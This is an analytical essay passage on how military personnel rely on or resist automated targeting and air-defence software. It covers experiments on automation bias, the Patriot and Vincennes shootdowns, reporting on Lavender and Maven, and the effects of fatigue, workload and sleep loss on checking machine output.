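Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees trusted their own eyes. But in the clips where the stranger came out of a cabin, trainees made many more mistakes when he carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The article reports model coefficients, not percentages. If these come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees who saw the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when he had a rifle and only 29% when he had a camera. On that reading, the trainees fired at most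 of the people holding cameras, and an accurate label didn't stop them. The result would then be less reassuring than it first appears, because the trainees ignored help they badly needed.

In the other set of clips, by the same calculation, trainees were right about 95% of the time, so the labels had little room to improve their accuracy. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels is zero, but within the margin of error they could have raised an even chance of deciding correctly to about 60% or lowered it to about 40%. The result therefore rules out trainees simply obeying the labels, but not a modest influence in either direction.

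### Software compared with human analysts

The largest military sample comes from two experiments that Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the results in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*. The team built a close replica of a decision-support system that an armed force uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

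*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily on the software's information than on information from human intelligence officers. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the study's abstract nor his essay gives the size of the gap, so its practical importance is unclear.

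Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, asked whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or from people. A preference for human sources would not show whether decision-makers rely on AI correctly. Suppose half of all proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 80% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 70% of the strikes proposed by software. These officers are averse to the software compared with the analysts, but they still approve too many of its proposals. Calling their behaviour aversion in the strict sense would require knowing that the software's proposals deserved as much trust as the analysts'.

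Greater caution where many civilians may die could also be sensible. Asking for stronger evidence before such a strike is normal military practice, so only the extra suspicion of software needs explaining. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers approve whatever the machine proposes, as press reports have suggested happened with Israel's Lavender system.

American officers' attitudes are similarly conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in the technology each time on a five-point scale. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint survey,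 shows which features affect opinion when many change at once.

On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise ones. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control and international rules governed its use. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically, but the finding covers only what officers say they would do. The students in Skitka's experiment often followed their aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. The officers also read how precise the system was and how many people had died, information a commander doesn't have when the recommendation arrives.

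### What explanations do to trust

The Israeli experiments are the main military evidence on whether explanations change reliance on AI. *Black Box Warfare* tested "explainable AI", meaning features that show users the basis for a recommendation. In the second experiment, according to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, the strike scenarios included three items of source data. The abstract reports that these features reduced aversion to AI and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

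An explanation may give the officer something to check, such as a photograph of a supposed launcher, or it may make the recommendation look more thorough without helping anyone judge it. Either would close the gap between software and human analysts, but only being able to check the recommendation protects anyone from a wrong target.

The difference is visible only when one counts sound and unsound recommendations separately. If officers reviewed 900 sound recommendations and 100 unsound ones, they might approve 70% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones without explanations, and 80% and 30% with them. Aversion would have fallen and 90 more sound strikes would go ahead, but so would 10 more unsound ones. If the explanations had worked by exposing errors, approval of the unsound recommendations would have dropped. The published summaries of the Israeli study report changes in trust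 and in how personnel evaluated recommendations, but neither reports that personnel became better at telling sound recommendations from unsound ones.

Findings from outside the armed forces are mixed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs against automation bias prompt people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer with a minute to check the output could well get both kinds, with a bare confidence score at the top of the screen and 40 pages of intercepts behind it.

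Holbrook and colleagues propose a different remedy: making people think before they see the advice, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals. But participants in their own drone task had already chosen an answer, with as much time as they wanted, and still gave way in most disagreements. Thinking first doesn't help much when people can't look at the evidence again.

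### Why the results differ

The three experiments in which advice could be plainly right or wrong differ in several respects at once.

| Design | Holbrook and colleagues | Kahn and colleagues | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could check | Only their memory of a mark | The aircraft's shape, in the easier rounds | The stranger and the object, on video |
| What they heard about errors | The robot could be wrong | The adviser was fully tested, or still in testing | The labels could be wrong |
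| When the software's output appeared | After a first answer | After a first answer | While they watched |
| What counted as reliance | Changing the answer | Changing the answer | More or fewer correct decisions |
| Result | Most people gave way | A minority gave way | No significant effect |

The results best fit the explanation that people defer less to a machine when they can check the target by eye. People deferred most when the evidence was no longer visible, less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, and not measurably when they could watch a person on video. Differences between experiments are weak evidence because the participants also differed, but comparisons within experiments mostly support the same explanation. People in the drone task reversed their decisions more often when they were unsure, and Horowitz and Kahn found that the difficulty of the round mattered.

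The Australian experiment fits this pattern less well. Some of its footage had lower resolution, which should have made the labels more useful, but they still had no significant effect. Poor footage leads people to rely on labels only if they also feel unsure, and the trainees may have been confident but wrong.

Visible errors also change what people think of the system. In four experiments on civilian decisions, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can recognise with confidence. The robot in the drone task could never make such a mistake, because no participant could be certain that it was wrong. Labelling a camera as a rifle is a blatant mistake to anyone who sees the camera clearly, and it may make them trust the system's other labels less.

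Warnings that a system can be wrong explain less of these results than one might expect. Dobos and colleagues suspect that their trainees ignored the labels partly because the briefing said they might be inaccurate. But the drone participants heard a similar warning from the robot itself, and most of them still deferred to it. A warning may help only when people can see the object, because it then gives them a reason to look. Once the object is gone, the warning may only add to their doubt about both their own answer and the robot's.

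In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants answered before they saw the software's answer, which probably reduced their reliance on it because they already had a view to defend. These experiments may therefore understate reliance in an office where analysts start from a list of targets proposed by software. The Australian experiment was closer to that situation because its labels were on the screen from the start, though a label influences people less than a recommendation does.

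The findings also depend on how the researchers measured reliance. The drone experiment measured how often people abandoned an answer, and a high rate can do little harm if most of the abandoned answers were wrong. The Australian team measured correct decisions, which could stay level even if labels swayed some trainees towards the right choice and others away from it. The Israeli team compared approval of software with approval of human analysts. The same group of people could easily defer when they can't check, ignore labels when they feel certain, and trust a colleague more than a program throughout.

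The experiments suggest that people tend to follow software when they are unsure and can't check it independently, and tend to resist it when they feel able to judge for themselves, whether or not they are. The experiments don't establish a single rate of automation bias. A recommendation based on months of phone records is much more like the drone task than the video clips, because the officer can't see the pattern that produced it. The Israeli result is a reason for caution about this comparison, because those personnel also had to judge intelligence they hadn't gathered, and they became more reluctant.

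### Conditions the experiments left out

In the aircraft and drone tasks, the advice was wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field such a system, and one that is right 95% of the time poses a different problem. Earlier research on dependable aids found that people check less after a long run of correct output. A soldier who would catch a wrong label in the first hour might miss the same label after three weeks without an error. These experiments can't show how large this effect is, because 10 or 12 trials are too few to produce a long run of correct advice.

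The experiments also did not reproduce the pace of the work. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Officers in a targeting cell may handle hundreds of cases in a day, working late at night with other tasks waiting and a superior asking for more. Time limits of 7 or 10 seconds rush each decision but do not produce the fatigue of a twelve-hour shift.

In these experiments, no one died if a participant made a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues used pictures of children to raise the stakes in their drone experiments, and participants said they took the task seriously, but the researchers accept that it was not particularly stressful. The West Point cadets earned bonus points for completing the survey, whatever they answered. Real consequences might make people more careful, as the Israeli personnel were when the expected collateral damage was high, but they might also make it more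 attractive to let a machine share the decision. Soldiers who know that researchers will read their answers may also treat a controversial technology more warily than they would on duty.

These experiments are nearly all about commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The drone task always gave participants the robot's opinion and then asked for a decision. Neither experiment reproduces the situation of an officer whose software fails to flag a bus full of civilians, because that officer receives no opinion and isn't asked for a decision.

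## Over-reliance and mistrust in real operations

Real operations involve the danger and deaths that were missing from the experiments, but investigators cannot rerun them without the software. They have to reconstruct from logs and memories what the machine displayed, what else the crew knew and how long the crew had to act. The public record supports such a reconstruction fairly well for two older air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, but much less well for the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran.

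### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

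The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, most likely in its power supply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they had poor information about other aircraft in the air.

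The crew had made a commission error, but it is less clear that they trusted the system more than they should have, given what they knew. Their one check, for a transponder reply, agreed with the computer. But the computer had classified the track partly by its missing reply, so the crew were in effect counting the same evidence twice. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

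The staff who choose the criteria and write the training can work out how often alarms will be false, which a crew looking at one symbol can't do. Suppose the criteria wrongly fit one friendly flight in 2,000, and coalition aircraft make 10,000 flights past the batteries while Iraq fires a single anti-radiation missile. The system would then raise five false alarms and one real one. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in identifying false alarms.

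According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed both the transponder and the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

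### The order that fired on an F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's assessment of the human side of both accidents.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had units leave the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from battalion level, told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and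 destroyed the F/A-18.

The false track was wrong advice, and the director may well have believed it, but had not yet decided to shoot. Someone who distrusted the track could have given the same order to save time while examining it. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Specialists in cockpit automation call this mode confusion, in which a person expects the machine to do one thing when its current setting makes it do another.

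An Army board later concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. His early studies, from the late 1970s to 1984, supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The Army at first instructed units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly too fast for people to manage each step, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it. Hawley warned the Army's training and system developers in 1992, without success. Because he had taken a side long before the accidents, the British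 inquiry's separate finding that crews learned to trust the system is valuable.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 accident study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), broadly agrees. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics described the training as rote drill. According to the study, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did. CSET concludes that operators had become biased towards trusting the system without question, though most of its evidence concerns what the Army told them to do.

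*Machine Failing* (2024) looks at an earlier stage, when armed forces acquire software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer's tracking became less precise because it had run for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for that long. More vigilant operators could have done little about this. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues more generally that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed by the time a force fields a system. Patriot's automatic mode fits this argument, because Hawley found it mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

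Crews did rely too much on Patriot, but much of that reliance came from the Army, whose defaults, rules and training set how far they should follow the machine. Individual bias may have added to it, but the accidents don't show how much, because the crews did roughly what the Army had taught them.

### What Aegis recorded in 1988

CSET contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a shipboard air defence system with very similar functions. On Aegis ships, several sailors help identify a radar track even when the system could do it alone, which CSET describes as a bias towards the human. This approach can also go wrong, and CSET gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing about 290 people.

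According to CSET, Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification, and they use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They cite the CSET study, which Kahn co-wrote, so the two accounts are not independent.

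The Navy's inquiry supports only part of this account. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and reviews by his superiors. Navy analysts reconstructed the engagement from the Vincennes's data tapes, and their results differ sharply from the message the ship sent later that day.

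| Item | What the ship's system recorded | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, and no Mode II | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft | A radar track, with no measurement of type | An F-14 fighter |

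Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew got it wrong. Even so, a climbing aircraft with a Mode III transponder isn't necessarily an airliner. The inquiry noted that Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and at times followed civilian air routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. That was left to human judgement. Crowe was defending both the system and the captain, but the tapes support him on this point because they record the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and codes, but not its type.

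The ship's displays showed the wrong identification because the crew had entered it. An operator first classified the track as unknown and assumed to be an enemy, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain. That screen couldn't show altitude in real time. An officer who relied on it would have seen a hostile fighter, and would have had to read a smaller display to learn that the aircraft was climbing. Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly, but it could not judge what the aircraft was.

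### How the crew came to see a fighter

The F-14 report began with an instrument that the crew used to query transponders. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But the instrument didn't follow the airliner and kept picking up replies from near the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably answered with the Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor attributed that reply to the airliner. The instrument's poor design and the supervisor's haste together produced the false cue, and the crew trusted the equipment too much when they accepted it.

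The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its two guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment across the control room. Captain William Rogers knew of the approaching aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, the head of Central Command, judged that he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that the aircraft wasn't answering radio warnings. When one officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

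A petty officer then began reporting, with growing agitation, that the aircraft was losing height. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He testified that data meant nothing to him at that point because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfilment" had played a part. Once people were convinced that an F-14 was attacking, they may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief.

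Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis. The crew made too little use of its altitude reading. But the adviser doesn't seem to have considered the reading at all, so his failure looks more like complacency than algorithm aversion. He seems to have trusted a colleague in the way that complacent operators usually trust an automated aid.

Another possible explanation involves the computer's track numbers. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the Navy's heritage command, writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its first track number, 4474. By then the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. The answer that 4474 was descending at 450 knots therefore correctly described the jet, not the airliner. If this account is right, the crew asked for the computer's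 output under an outdated number and believed the answer, rather than rejecting the output.

Fogarty didn't adopt this explanation. He suggested that the petty officer had confused range with altitude, and he ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131. That doesn't rule out confusion over 4474, though. His timeline shows an operator briefly calling up track 4474 about two minutes before the shootdown, when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was actually 385. The similar speeds make Cox's account more plausible than the formal conclusion suggests, though they don't prove that the crew mixed up the two aircraft.

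The best candidate for automation bias that day was a decision by David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking the airliner. Carlson judged the airliner to be no threat. According to Cox, he did not send his assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. He was probably right about the radar, but the Vincennes had not reached his conclusion, and he could have passed it on in a few seconds.

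All this weakens the contrast between a Navy that trusts its people and an Army that trusts its machines. CSET illustrates the Navy's scepticism with a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warns sailors that transponder equipment may malfunction, but it also tells them to assume a contact is hostile if time is short and they can't get the correct reply. This instruction is close to the rule under which the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado.

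### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The public argument over Israel's targeting software relies mainly on interviews and official statements, with no evidence comparable to the Vincennes tapes. The software includes Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

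The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its systems as tools and databases that help analysts bring together intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later press report by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the account of decisions made within seconds is probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss this only in a footnote and don't weigh the competing testimony.

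Twenty seconds would be alarming if that was all the human attention a target received, but less so if it was a final confirmation after an analyst had spent hours on the intelligence. The magazine's sources and the military disagree about that earlier work. On either account, checking the target's sex adds very little. If Lavender wrongly marked 100 of every 1,000 people and 95 of those 100 were men, the check would remove five mistakes and leave 95.

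The magazine's account and the one Kahn and colleagues prefer both put the main decision to rely on the software with commanders, although they differ greatly over how careful the resulting checks were. The magazine's sources described an instruction from the army, which they said had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a choice.

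One way to separate individual bias from ordered reliance is to ask whether an officer who relied on the software to exactly the right degree would have approved the same strike. If that officer was allowed to reject the target, had the evidence to do so and would have done so, the original officer's judgement was at fault. If the rules required acceptance or left no time to open the file, that officer would have approved the strike too, so the reliance was ordered. The two can also reinforce each other. For example, an officer who spends months approving targets on instruction may stop looking for errors even when the rules allow it.

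Setting a confidence threshold is a less visible way of giving an order. Suppose software scores 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are militants. At a strict threshold, it marks 500 people as militants and is wrong about 25 of them. If commanders who want more targets lower the threshold, it marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100. Four times as many people are then wrongly marked, even though the officers who review the software's choices think and work as before.

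Individual bias may still have contributed in Gaza. An investigator would need to find cases in which officers were free to refuse, had evidence against the target and approved the strike anyway. The Israeli replica experiment, in which personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software, gives some reason to doubt that Israeli officers generally defer to machines, but it can't show what they did under wartime orders.

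### Maven in the war against Iran

Public statements about the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran are mostly about speed. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that Maven got information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, and that software like it was a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write more cautiously that news stories and Central Command's statements suggest AI tools made the pace of the attacks possible.

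Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions leaves open how long officers in the Iran campaign had for each target, what Maven showed them, and how many of its proposals they rejected. The answers can't be inferred from speed, because the hours saved may have come from clerical work. These details matter because a person also made the final decision to fire on Flight 655, and the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado.

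These statements also don't justify blaming Maven for a particular mistaken strike. To establish its role, investigators would need to know whether its output was wrong, whether someone relied on that output, and whether that person had information that should have led them to refuse. A strike can go wrong because of an outdated database entry, a planner's misreading of a correct one, or a commander's decision to accept a known risk. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give two examples of mistaken attacks from before Maven existed: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

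A rise in the number of mistakes wouldn't prove automation bias either. If a force makes 1,000 strikes in the time it once took to make 100, and 2% still go wrong, mistaken strikes rise from two to 20. The software would have contributed to the increase by making the larger campaign possible, which could matter a great deal to the people under attack, but the officers' judgement would be no worse than before.

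### Hindsight, secrecy and missing denominators

Investigators mostly study disasters, not the times a crew rightly trusts a warning or overrules a bad one, so case histories can't show how often crews do either. The few totals that exist are hard to use. Hawley writes that the two shootdowns were among 11 ballistic missile engagements by Patriot in the 2003 war. That would be a terrible record, but it is unclear which engagements belong in the total, because the British inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which is not a ballistic missile. It would also help to know how many friendly aircraft passed the batteries safely and how many false alarms crews dismissed.

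A reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice its steady climb and civilian route, but the captain saw an unidentified aircraft coming from an airfield that fighters used. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. According to the Department of Defense report, 125 of these challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial ones. These figures don't give the odds that this aircraft was military, because hundreds of airliners crossed the Gulf each week and ships rarely needed to challenge them. But they do help explain why a crew that had already issued a challenge expected a fighter.

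Memory is less reliable than a recording. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered low or falling altitudes that the aircraft never had before the missiles hit it. One said he couldn't get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. Without the tapes, investigators might well have accepted a descent that several witnesses agreed on. But analysts couldn't recover from the tapes what the captain and his senior officers had called up on their own displays, so they couldn't check what those officers had looked at. No such tapes are publicly available to check the testimony about Gaza, which comes from both officers and the military.

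Armed forces also choose what to release. Cox writes that the public version of the 1988 report initially left out the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats. Admiral Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. The omission affects the diagnosis, because it matters whether the captain helped create the danger or was surprised by it. In the Tornado case, it helped that two armed forces investigated the same accident and shared their evidence. Such cooperation will be rare when the people killed are from the other side.

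A well-documented case can still disprove a general claim. The Tornado case shows that a person who must decide on each launch does not always catch the machine's mistakes, and the Vincennes case shows that accurate data on a console does not always correct a frightened crew. To tell individual bias from ordered reliance in Gaza or Iran, investigators would need the written rules for accepting a target, the software's output as the officer saw it, how long each file stayed open, and how many proposals officers rejected. Much of that probably exists in military records, but the forces that hold them control access.

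## How speed, fatigue and lost practice affect judgement

The experiments on targeting decisions left out the long shifts and heavy caseloads of targeting cells and drone crews. Such conditions can lead people with a mild tendency to trust software to approve its mistakes, but some of them make people rely on software less.

### Long watches

Vigilance, or sustained attention to something that rarely changes, fades over time. In standard laboratory tasks, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes.

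*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) tested whether attention also fades when people have several jobs to do. In the experiment, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the strike task, they saw a still picture of two to seven tanks, in which friendly and hostile tanks differed slightly in size and gun length. Software marked the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule the recommendation. The software was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the others.

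Students with the less reliable software kept up their accuracy for about 45 minutes, then got steadily worse for an hour. By the seventh 15-minute period, the drop had an effect size of about 2, where 0.8 counts as large. Students with the more reliable software declined less. Both groups recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. Each 15-minute period included only seven to nine strike decisions, so a few hard pictures could have shifted the averages.

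A Reaper crew may therefore stay alert for longer than laboratory tests suggest, but it also watches for much longer than two hours. Having something to do seems to help. Wohleber's team cites an earlier drone simulation in which attention did not decline when people could use the mouse to destroy threats they spotted. An analyst who only confirms what software has found gets less of this benefit.

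In the strike task, the students agreed with the software less as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers suggest that assessing the software was an extra task, which students stopped doing when they were tired.

Some of the fall in agreement could also have come from plain mistakes. Suppose the software is right 87% of the time, a fresh student is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will agree in about 80% of cases. If tiredness lowers the student's accuracy to 70%, they will agree in only about 65%, even if the student's opinion of the software hasn't changed. This can't be the full explanation, because accuracy and agreement changed differently over the two hours.

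### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People gain much of this awareness by doing a task by hand, but may not gain it by watching software do the task. Specialists call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which operators are poorly prepared to take over when the automation fails.

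Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the loss of situation awareness with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. How much control people had kept over the task affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

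In a targeting cell, software might follow four lorries through a town while an analyst watches the labels it assigns to them. The lorries pass under a bridge, and the software mixes up their labels when the lorries come out. An analyst who had tracked the lorries by hand might remember that children had climbed into the fourth one, but this one has to replay the video. If that takes three minutes and the aircraft overhead has four minutes of fuel left, one minute remains for the decision.

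The effect may depend on which part of the work the software takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided control of a system into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They tested 30 people in simulations that split these tasks differently between person and computer and included several automation failures. An autopilot mainly carries out a choice, whereas a targeting system like Maven also monitors and generates options. An officer using such a system may therefore know what was ordered but not which facts led to it.

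### More targets than time

Time pressure can make people depend on software without changing their opinion of it. Suppose three analysts receive 60 proposed targets in an hour, six of them unsound, and a full check takes 12 minutes and always finds the fault. The analysts can fully check 15 proposals. If they pick these at random, they will catch 1.5 of the unsound ones on average, and 4.5 will get through. If the software starts to send 120 proposals an hour with the same accuracy, 12 will be unsound. The analysts will still catch 1.5 on average, but 10.5 will get through, even if they trust the software no more than before.

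In practice, analysts would choose the proposals that looked most doubtful. They would do better than this if the faults were visible at a glance, but a wrong identity based on phone records is usually harder to spot.

High workload can also lead people to use automation less. Wohleber's team describes an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, who used the same drone simulator but gave people far more to do. The overloaded participants were less accurate, left more pictures unexamined and used the automation less. By contrast, people sorting shapes in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) were more likely to ask for automated help when items were difficult, and were more influenced by it.

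These results are compatible because someone stuck on one hard question has a reason to ask for help, while someone with eight jobs may not have time to read the help already on the screen. A targeting officer at a busy hour has both problems, and neither experiment shows which would have the stronger effect.

### Sleep loss and acute stress

The best evidence on sleep loss in service members comes from a study of the search for mines and other threats on the seabed. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept active-duty personnel awake for about 24 hours and analysed results from 36 of them. All had formal training in the task. They searched sonar images in four sessions of up to three hours each, the first starting at 7 a.m. and the last at 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions,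 software circled possible targets, including some false ones, and they accepted or rejected each circle.

With the software's help, participants detected targets as accurately at the end as at the start. But they trusted it less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. For example, a rested analyst might rate their confidence at 5 out of 5 for real targets and 2 for rocks, while a tired one gives both a 4. In real searches the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy the object, so even a rested commander may be relying on a tired analyst's ratings.

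The experiment doesn't prove that the software protected the tired participants, because none of them searched without it after a night awake. Everyone's only unaided session was at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day. Their trust may also have fallen because each session showed them more false alarms.

Tired people can also become more careful with automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) studied how a decision aid's effects depend on its user's state. The same researchers had observed in 2009 that fatigued operators tended to compensate by looking up more information. This is sensible when there is time, but a crew with 20 seconds can't look up much.

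Sleep loss can also weaken users' own judgement, and so their ability to catch a machine's errors. UT Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009) describes an experiment with 49 West Point cadets, 21 of whom went without sleep between two sessions a day apart. The sleepless cadets became worse at rapid classification, which involves combining several visual cues at once instead of applying a rule. The researchers compared this to deciding in an instant whether someone is an enemy, a civilian or a fellow soldier. The cadets had no automated aid, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have relied on one.

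Sleep loss may make it harder to weigh up an attack, as well as to see the target. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sleep loss impaired people's ability to evaluate risks and rewards. A commander makes a similar judgement when comparing the value of a target with the expected harm to civilians.

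Acute stress is the immediate reaction to danger or extreme demand, and people often say it narrows attention. The air defence adviser on the Vincennes, who overlooked the altitude on his own display, fits this description. In Wohleber's experiment, students who were more distressed left more pictures unexamined, but distress did not predict how often they agreed with the software. The paper's text reports the link with unexamined pictures this way, but the coefficients in its table have the opposite sign. The students rated their distress after the session, so falling behind may have caused it.

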